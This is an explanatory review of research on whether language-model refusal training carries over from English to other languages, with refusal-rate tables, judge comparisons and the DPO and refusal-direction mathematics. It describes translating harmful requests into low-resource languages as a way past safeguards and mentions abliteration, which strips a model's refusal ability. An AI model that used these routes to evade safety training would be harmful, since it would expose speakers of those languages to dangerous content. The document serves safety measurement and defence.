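# Cross-lingual transfer of safety training and the English-centred internal space of language models

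## What does it mean for safety training to carry over from one language to another?

Safety training carries over from one language to another when teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests in the first language also makes it more likely to refuse them in the second. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Most of the training examples are in English, but people use the models in many other languages. If the training does not carry over, a model may answer a request in Yoruba that it would decline in English. Transfer also raises the more theoretical question of whether a model has one set of values or something closer to separate habits for separate languages.

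### How pretraining divides the languages

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next piece. The second stage, which includes safety training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers still use this approach. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large, diverse datasets and then put it through further steps.

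How well a model handles a language depends heavily on how much of that language was in its pretraining text. The best-documented example is an older one, Meta's Llama 2, a family of openly downloadable models. Its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), breaks down the pretraining text by language: 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Another 8.38% was labelled "unknown", which includes some program code. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili are not among the languages Meta listed as above 0.005%. Meta also warns that the model may not be suitable for use in languages other than English.

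Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), so even a small share of its training data could be a lot of text. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that German made up 3.4 billion tokens and Chinese 2.6 billion, and they count Llama 2 as multilingual for that reason. By the same arithmetic, a language at Meta's 0.005% cut-off had about 100 million tokens.

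Figures for newer models are harder to find. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives Llama 3.1 a score of zero on language composition. Meta described a tool that recognises 176 languages and reported a broad mix with 8% multilingual text, but did not publish each language's share. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the shares by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages, assuming that a model's output resembles its training data. Their estimates of the English share are 92.3% for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where most of the remainder is Chinese. When they tried the method on Llama 2, the ranking of languages matched Meta's published one fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.8), which is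 better evidence for the order of the languages than for the exact percentages.

For comparison, Takase and Honda put English at 43.0% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. So the models are more heavily weighted towards English than the archive is. The organisation that runs the archive, also called Common Crawl, acknowledges that its data has always favoured English.

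Because the actual training mixtures are mostly secret, researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl as a stand-in. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. English, German, Chinese and Japanese are in their top group, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are in the bottom one. The labels reflect the amount of web text and have little to do with the number of speakers, which is why Hindi is in the middle group with Greek and Hebrew.

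### How a model learns to refuse

Learning to predict text doesn't specifically teach a model to refuse requests. In an example from Meta's report on *Llama 2*, Meta asked an early version of the chat model for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, and the model wrote one with a story about a robbery. After safety training, the model refused and explained why such emails are unethical and possibly illegal.

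Safety training follows pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. At Meta, annotators first wrote prompts that they thought might provoke unsafe behaviour, then wrote a safe and helpful reply to each, and the model learned to imitate the replies. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta found that the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators', and switched to preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. An annotator writes a prompt, reads several answers from the model and picks the safest. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. A common newer form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does not use a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better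 one more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the model before this training.

Safety training can also generalize too broadly, so that a model refuses harmless requests. Llama 2 did this more often as Meta added safety data. These refusals stayed rare on ordinary requests (about 0.05%) but were much more common on prompts that only look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. A model that refused every request in Yoruba would decline all the harmful ones but be useless in that language. Any claim about refusal therefore needs both the harmful refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the harmless refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines.

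Safety training in English carries over to Yoruba, for example, if the model then declines more harmful requests in Yoruba while still answering harmless ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that the model reply in the language of the prompt. This condition is easy to overlook because most refusal counts include refusals written in English, even when the person asking reads only Polish.

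### Why the examples are mostly English

The method doesn't require English. The obstacle is mostly the labour of writing prompts and replies and judging the comparisons. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and identified the lack of preference data from native speakers, along with thin pretraining, as one of the main causes of weak safety in low-resource languages.

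Public datasets suggest how heavily safety data favours English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open safety datasets, of which 113 are exclusively in English and ten exclusively in Chinese. One dataset spans 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. This is indirect evidence about training, since only six of the 144 datasets consist of model interactions written specifically for training and most of the others exist for testing. Companies' own collections could be more varied, but what Meta disclosed about Llama 2 is not very encouraging. Its instructions to annotators list non-English languages as an "attack vector", alongside misspelling and role play. This treats another language as a way to disguise a harmful request, although most people in the world ordinarily speak a language other than English.

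Safety research also leans toward English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They selected papers whose abstracts mention "safe" or "safety", removed the 28% that were about something else, and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, even though work on other languages also grew. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English.

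In Yong and colleagues' survey, 50.6% of the English-only papers never mention that the language is English, whereas every paper on another language names it. Readers can therefore easily take a result about English for a result about language models in general. Papers on other languages tend to cover many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers around 30 languages and leaves little room to learn anything about Afrikaans. Yong and colleagues chose the venues they surveyed because they expected them to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences, so the survey may well understate the imbalance in the field.

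They also found that of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had any account of safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Since then, Anthropic has tested refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian and found minimal differences between them, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. None of these languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds, so the result is reassuring about larger languages but doesn't show whether the same holds for low-resource ones.

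### What happens inside the model

To ask why refusal does or does not carry over, researchers look at what the model computes between the request and the reply. The model first cuts a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama 2 has 32,000 entries. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 model. The lists pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer updates them:

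new list = old list + a correction computed from the lists of this token and all earlier tokens

The list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks the next token and repeats the process. Because the final token's hidden state draws on everything before it, researchers often treat it as a summary of the whole prompt.

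A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and this geometric view turns out to be useful. Some properties of a text vary along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. Finding the direction for harmfulness takes little more than averaging. Aziz and colleagues run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through a model, average the final-token hidden states of each set at one layer, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1. With H for the harmful average, N for the harmless average and |H − N| for the distance between them, the harmfulness direction is

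v = (H − N) / |H − N|

The harmfulness score of a prompt with hidden state h is the dot product h · v, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of h and v. It measures how far the prompt lies along the direction v.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (4,1) and harmless ones average (1,1). The difference is (3,0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the direction (1,0). A new prompt at (3,5) scores 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, which is closer to the harmful average of 4 than to the harmless average of 1. The 5 has no effect on the score. It might reflect the prompt's topic or language, and a translation of the prompt at (3,−2) would also score 3.

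A score like this shows that a researcher can read harmfulness off the hidden state, but not that the model uses this information. The usual test of whether it does is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden states while it runs. The new hidden state is h + λv, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 2, the prompt at (3,5) moves to (5,5), and its score rises from 3 to 5. If the model now refuses more often, the direction plays some part in producing refusals. Several papers call it the refusal direction, though the construction above sorts prompts only by whether they are harmful, not by how the model responds to them.

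### Two findings that do not seem to fit

Models refuse harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found that, across three models, the refusal rate for such requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet models appear to handle many languages in a partly shared space in their middle layers, where texts with the same meaning have similar hidden states. Wendler and colleagues found signs that in Llama 2 this space is closer to English than to other languages.

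If languages share a representation of meaning inside the model, that seems to imply that refusal should carry over between them. Suppose a harmful request in English and its Yoruba translation produce nearly the same hidden state in the middle layers. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both. English safety training has trained those layers to turn such a state into a refusal, so the model should refuse the Yoruba request too.

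Poor comprehension does not seem to fully explain why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Takase and Honda found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.8% of school maths problems in English and 54.8% in Swahili, a drop of a little under a third. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, the same model's rate of refusing harmful requests was about three fifths lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This comparison is rough and suggestive at best, because the first figure is for Swahili alone and the second averages six languages. Yong and colleagues point to a related puzzle in earlier work, where training a model to produce less toxic or biased text can carry over well to other languages but refusal training does not.

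The argument could fail at any step. A model that has seen very little Yoruba may not map a Yoruba request into the shared space. Or it may map the request there but give it a harmfulness score too low to trigger a refusal. The model may also have learned to refuse partly from features of English wording, which no translation would preserve. Finally, languages may share the space less evenly than the argument assumes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but relatedness should hardly matter if the model mapped every language into the same space.

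Researchers disagree about which step fails. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the patterns that mark harm in English. But Aziz and colleagues find that a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones. The two results may be compatible, since a weak signal can still be enough to separate the two kinds of prompt.

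Refusal is only one part of a model's values, the easiest to count. The larger question is whether a model has, or could have, a value core, meaning a single set of values that would govern its behaviour in every language. Refusal rates don't directly show this, because a model with a value core could still answer a harmful request in Yoruba if it didn't understand the request.

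## How much less often do models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages?

In tests by Aziz and colleagues, three small open models refused harmful requests about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Most of the commercial models tested give few unsafe answers overall, and some are least safe in English, but the tests of commercial models cover fewer languages.

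Lemofouet and colleagues recount two early measurements, both from 2023. Yong and two co-authors translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and reported a 79% success rate in getting answers from GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

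### Rates in small open models

Many of the newer figures come from PolyRefuse, a multilingual set of harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from three English test sets and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, then used Google Translate to translate them all into 13 languages. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. Every language has the same 572 harmful test requests, so differences in refusal rates between languages can't come from the choice of requests.

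Aziz and colleagues gave these requests to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The number in each name is roughly how many billion parameters the model has, meaning the internal numbers that training adjusts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the judge and labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The harmful refusal rates, in per cent, were:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
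|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Average of 10 high-resource languages | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Average of 7 medium-resource languages | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| Average of 6 low-resource languages | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 74.3 | 44.8 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 67.0 | 40.9 |
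| Yoruba | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 |

The three models' average refusal rate falls from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages, so most of the drop comes between the last two groups. Gemma's rate falls by 24 percentage points from high-resource to low-resource languages, while Qwen's falls by 57. Gemma refuses more harmful requests in Swahili than Llama does in German (81.3%).

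In low-resource languages, the models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests, which is higher than in English but still far below their refusal rate for harmful requests. Some individual cases differ from these averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals did not depend on whether a request was harmful. In Yoruba, which looks like Qwen's best low-resource language in the table, it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests.

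Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. This order matches a standard ranking of languages by the resources available for language technology, in which English is at the top, Belarusian in the middle, Yoruba lower, and Bashkir and Tajik near the bottom. Belarusian is also closely related to Russian, which probably helps the model refuse. The number of speakers doesn't explain the order, since Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers, Tajik 8.4 million and Belarusian 5.1 million.

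The amount of training text may not fully explain refusal rates, however. Wang and colleagues tested the same three small models as Aziz and colleagues in 14 languages. The models complied with between 0.4% and 9.6% of harmful requests in English and between 56.6% and 82.9% in Yoruba, which fits the usual pattern. But Llama complied with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, compared with 10.0% in Thai, even though Japanese is a high-resource language and Thai is only a medium-resource one.

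### How much depends on the judge

Some of the weakness in Japanese and Korean may come from the way researchers count refusals. Nobody reads tens of thousands of answers in 23 languages, so a judge model labels them. Wang and colleagues translated each answer back into English and gave it to WildGuard, an open model that recognises refusals. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers in the original language, and then checked how the results changed with two other judges, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. For Llama 3.1 8B, the four judges give these harmful refusal rates, in per cent:

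| Judge | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.0 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| WildGuard, after translation into English | 98.1 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.6 |

The judges differ by at most 6 points on English but by up to 45 on Korean. The WildGuard row comes from a separate run by Wang and colleagues, which may account for a little of its difference. The other three rows are based on the same answers. If PolyGuard is right, Llama refuses almost as often in Japanese and Korean as in English.

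It isn't clear which judge is right. Some judges may miss refusals because they are polite and indirect. In a joint test by government AI safety institutes, annotators noticed that refusals in Japanese and Korean tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). That test used other models, so this explanation is only a guess about Llama.

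The gap for low-resource languages is better supported. PolyGuard supports none of the six languages, but Qwen3Guard supports four, and switching to it changed the average harmful refusal rate in those four by less than 4 points for every model. The exact size of the gap is less certain. For Gemma in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini classified 66.6% of responses to harmful requests as refusals, while WildGuard, using English translations, classified 43.4% as refusals. Both rates are far below the rate in English, but they imply gaps of about 31 and 56 points respectively.

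Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels by hand for 600 responses in the six low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. Agreement was lowest in Burmese (88%). In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labelled a response as a refusal when the human annotator considered it an answer, so the true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably a little lower than the table above shows. The annotators worked from machine translations, so a bad translation could have misled them too.

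A judge's input limit may also distort measured refusal rates. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of ten African languages, reports low refusal of unsafe prompts in most of them and higher refusal of the same prompts in English. But the African-language rates rose when the researchers replaced the baseline judge with one of their own. They suggest that the baseline judge may have truncated some answers, while the new one could read longer inputs.

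The institutes' test gives a broader check because people labelled the answers in all ten of its languages. Human and automatic labels differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. In the most common disagreement, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the automatic judge accepted it. These errors make a model look safer than it is. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, so a judge's reliability doesn't depend only on how much text is available in a language.

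### What translation does to the requests

Translation can also change a request's meaning. Aziz and colleagues translated the PolyRefuse requests back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. The average scores ranged from 88 out of 100, for harmful requests in Khmer, to almost 98 for the highest-scoring European languages. This shows that the rough meaning usually survives, but a translated request may still sound unnatural to a Khmer speaker or be less harmful than the original.

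Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, read 19 supposedly harmful prompts that models had answered in Latvian and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. The test counts answering such a prompt as a failure, even though the model has done nothing wrong. If this happens more often in languages that translation software handles badly, it exaggerates the gap. Ivanova reviewed the translations by hand, but relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native command of the three languages tested, and was least confident about Bashkir. The 87.9% figure for Bashkir should therefore be treated with some caution, although mistranslation would have to be extremely common to account for most of it.

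Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate translation errors from other causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into nine languages, and borrowed a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The probability of a safe answer is

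P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety and δ is an adjustment for the language. The second describes the difficulty: β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language is in general, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

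If α is 1 and the first bracket exceeds the second by 2, the chance of a safe answer is about 88%. If a prompt is unusually hard in Javanese, with a τ of 1, the difference shrinks to 1 and the chance falls to about 73%. A bad translation would change τ, because it affects one prompt in one language.

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. This is fairly reassuring about MultiJail, but less so about PolyRefuse, which relies on machine translation and includes languages with much less text.

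### When a non-refusal is not an answer

The compliance rate is normally one minus the harmful refusal rate. This assumes that a model either refuses or helps, but in low-resource languages it often does neither. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined the request. This rule is sensible for measuring refusal, but it counts unusable answers as non-refusals, so Llama's 20.8% refusal rate in Yoruba doesn't mean it gave useful help with the other 79.2% of harmful requests.

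Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, measured how much this matters in Somali. Four small open models received 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, in translations that a native speaker had verified. The judge could label an answer as refused, complied or unclear. With 100 requests per language, the counts are also percentages:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
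|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Llama's refusal rate dropped by 93 points in Somali, but it complied with only 12 of the requests. Most of the rest got incoherent, off-topic or wrong-language text. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, also refused less often in Somali than in English, yet it complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4, compared with 17 in English). Dahir read all 30 Somali answers that the judge had marked as compliance. Nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all of them from Gemma.

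The models did just as badly on harmless requests. Dahir gave each model 50 of them in Somali and rated 32% of Gemma's answers as helpful, 2% of Llama's and Aya's, and none of Qwen's. So three of the four models could barely answer any request in Somali, harmful or harmless. Gemma, the most capable of them, refused harmful requests most often but also wrote all the coherent harmful answers. This suggests that poor language skills currently hide part of the safety problem. A model that learns better Somali without learning to refuse in it would become more dangerous, although its refusal rate might not change.

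The Somali proportions don't necessarily hold for every low-resource language, because the same models may write much better Swahili than Somali. PolyRefuse results also don't separate useless answers from useful ones, so they are best read as a measure of how reliably a model declines. The rate of real harm is somewhere below the compliance rate.

### Larger and commercial models

Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and the versions in these tests are small enough to run on one graphics card. Researchers like them because anyone can download them and inspect their hidden states. Their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of the models most people use in late 2026, which are far larger and better at low-resource languages.

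Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on commercial models. They tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. The configurations differ partly in how randomly the model picks words. Each one answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million answers. Across all ten languages, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% depending on the configuration. The highest rate came from a Grok model, and no other family exceeded 11.8%.

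GPT models showed the familiar pattern, often giving the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference. Zhang and colleagues classified only 2.2% of Grok's answers as incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rate by less than one point. They also read a sample of 300 prompts and answers from the 22 configurations and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in low-resource languages.

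A low-resource gap is therefore not inevitable. It is unclear how general the reversal is, partly because Grok accounts for most of it. Many of the tested models are also small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the companies' strongest. Of the six low-resource languages in PolyRefuse, only Swahili is in MultiJail, and Gemma refused more often in Swahili than in any of the other five, so the tested models might refuse less often in Amharic or Burmese.

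Across ten repeats of each prompt, a model was also more likely to refuse on some attempts and comply on others when the prompt was in a low-resource language. A single run can therefore understate how often a model eventually gives an unsafe answer to someone who repeats the prompt.

Older results for large models were also mixed. Kanepajs and colleagues gave five leading models of 2024 a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied significantly more often in languages with less web text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant link between compliance and the amount of web text. That Llama model has 405 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the version that did badly on PolyRefuse, so size may help. But the EU languages are an easier test than Amharic or Yoruba,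 and 100 prompts per language are too few to detect a small effect.

The most alarming figures for a commercial model come from *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The evidence for a gap this large is weak. The test used only 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts were direct while the others had a fictional or cultural framing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of wording. The test also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, which would miss a refusal written in Yoruba.

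Recent commercial models seem to rarely refuse harmless requests, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four of them declined open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, declined none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash none. These were ordinary medical questions, but the rates could be higher for harmless requests that look dangerous.

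### What governments and developers have tested

The joint government test that Vij and colleagues describe covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. Institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The models are older than the paper's date suggests, because Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account of the test, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025.

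They measured whether an answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant, rather than whether it was a refusal. Human raters judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable on average, and every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. This gap is much smaller than the one in PolyRefuse, but the two results don't contradict each other, because these models are larger, most of the languages have more text, and an acceptable answer need not be a refusal. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, which the averages don't show. English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

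Developers' own results for low-resource languages are harder to find. Anthropic's refusal tests of Claude Mythos Preview covered seven languages, none of them low-resource. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, but an overall rate can easily be high even if the model does poorly in one language, especially if most of the test is in English.

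The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum says most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. It advises developers to report results separately for each language and to check automatic judges in each one.

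The Forum also points out that a commercial product is more than a model. Companies often add separate filters that screen requests and answers, so when a product fails in another language, the model, the filter or both may have failed. The PolyRefuse figures are for models without such filters. A product built on one of these models could be safer in Amharic than the model alone if its filter works in Amharic, which developers would also have to test.

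## How far does refusal training done only in English reach?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English also makes it refuse them far more often in other languages, but it usually still gives more harmful answers in those languages than a model trained in many languages does. The best evidence comes from European languages, so it is less certain how well English training works for languages such as Yoruba and Amharic.

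Developers rarely disclose which languages their safety data covers, so refusal rates in finished models can't isolate the effect of English-only refusal training. A model that refuses reliably in Thai may have learned this from English examples or from Thai ones. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not transfer reliably, but some of the evidence they cite has this weakness. A better test is to give copies of one model refusal training in different languages and compare them.

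### How DPO trains a model to refuse

Most of these experiments use DPO. Each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. In refusal training, x is a harmful request, w is a refusal and l is an answer that helps. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))])

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model gives the refusal, and π₀(w|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before the training gives it. π(l|x) and π₀(l|x) are the corresponding probabilities for the harmful answer. As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

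Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and σ(0) is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times as probable and the harmful answer one-tenth as probable. The logarithms are then about 2.3 and −2.3, the bracket is 4.6, and σ(0.46) is about 0.61. Each example changes the parameters in proportion to one minus this value. That factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.39, so the example still affects the parameters, but less strongly.

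The DPO formula condenses the older method that uses a reward model, which *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) describes. That method first trains the reward model r to make σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)) as large as possible. It then trains the chat model to maximise its reward minus a penalty of β log(π/π₀) for moving away from its starting point. If the chat model balances reward and penalty perfectly, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels this term and leaves the DPO formula.

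Nothing in the formula refers to language. English pairs make one English text more probable than another, and behaviour in Polish changes only if the training alters parameters that the model also uses for Polish. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, express this with gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. For a small step of English training, the change in the loss for another language is roughly

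change = −η (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient for English, g₂ is the gradient for the other language and η is the size of the step. In a model with two parameters, let g₁ be (3,1). If g₂ is (2,1), the dot product is 7 and English training reduces the other language's loss too. If g₂ is (−1,1), the dot product is −2 and English training makes the model slightly worse in that language.

### The RefusEU experiment

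The most direct test of English-only training is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, in which each request has a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote the requests to fit 14 categories of harm and ten styles, such as slang or role play. Each language has 2,889 pairs for training and 1,400 separate requests for testing.

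The starting models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that had lost most of their ability to refuse. Other developers had made them by abliteration, which removes the "refusal direction" from a model's hidden states. This direction is the mean difference between the hidden states on harmful and harmless instructions. If it is (1,0), for example, a hidden state of (3,5) becomes (0,5). Because these models answer most harmful requests, the effect of new training is easier to see.

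Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to train copies on four different sets of languages. Their higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and their lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the average share of test requests that received a harmful answer, in per cent:

| Training | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
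|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| Eleven languages without English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's original chat model | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

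English-only training carried over to the lower-resource languages, although it included no examples in them. In the 8B model, it even left fewer harmful answers in those languages than balanced training did (3.29% against 5.98%). The paper's conclusion that English alone is insufficient therefore depends on the 70B model, in which English-only training left 9.06% harmful answers and balanced training left 0.77%. Even in that model, the rate after English-only training was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, but only 2.1% in Polish.

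The 8B model's good result is less impressive because English-only training also made the model worse at replying in lower-resource languages. After the training, it replied in the language of the request only about half the time in this group, and in Slovak only 23% of the time, down from 84%. Another model scored its answers to everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, for correctness from 1 to 5. The average in the lower-resource languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so the damage seems to be mainly to its writing. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language.

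### Is English an especially good language to train in?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained copies of the 8B model on one language each, using the same number of pairs for every copy. Training in English worked best, leaving an average of 2.5% harmful answers across the 12 languages. French was second with 3.5%, and Latvian was worst with 20.8%. The Latvian-trained copy gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests and 8.1% of Latvian ones. The English-trained copy did so for 6.2% of Latvian requests. English training also worked better than training in the language itself for Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian.

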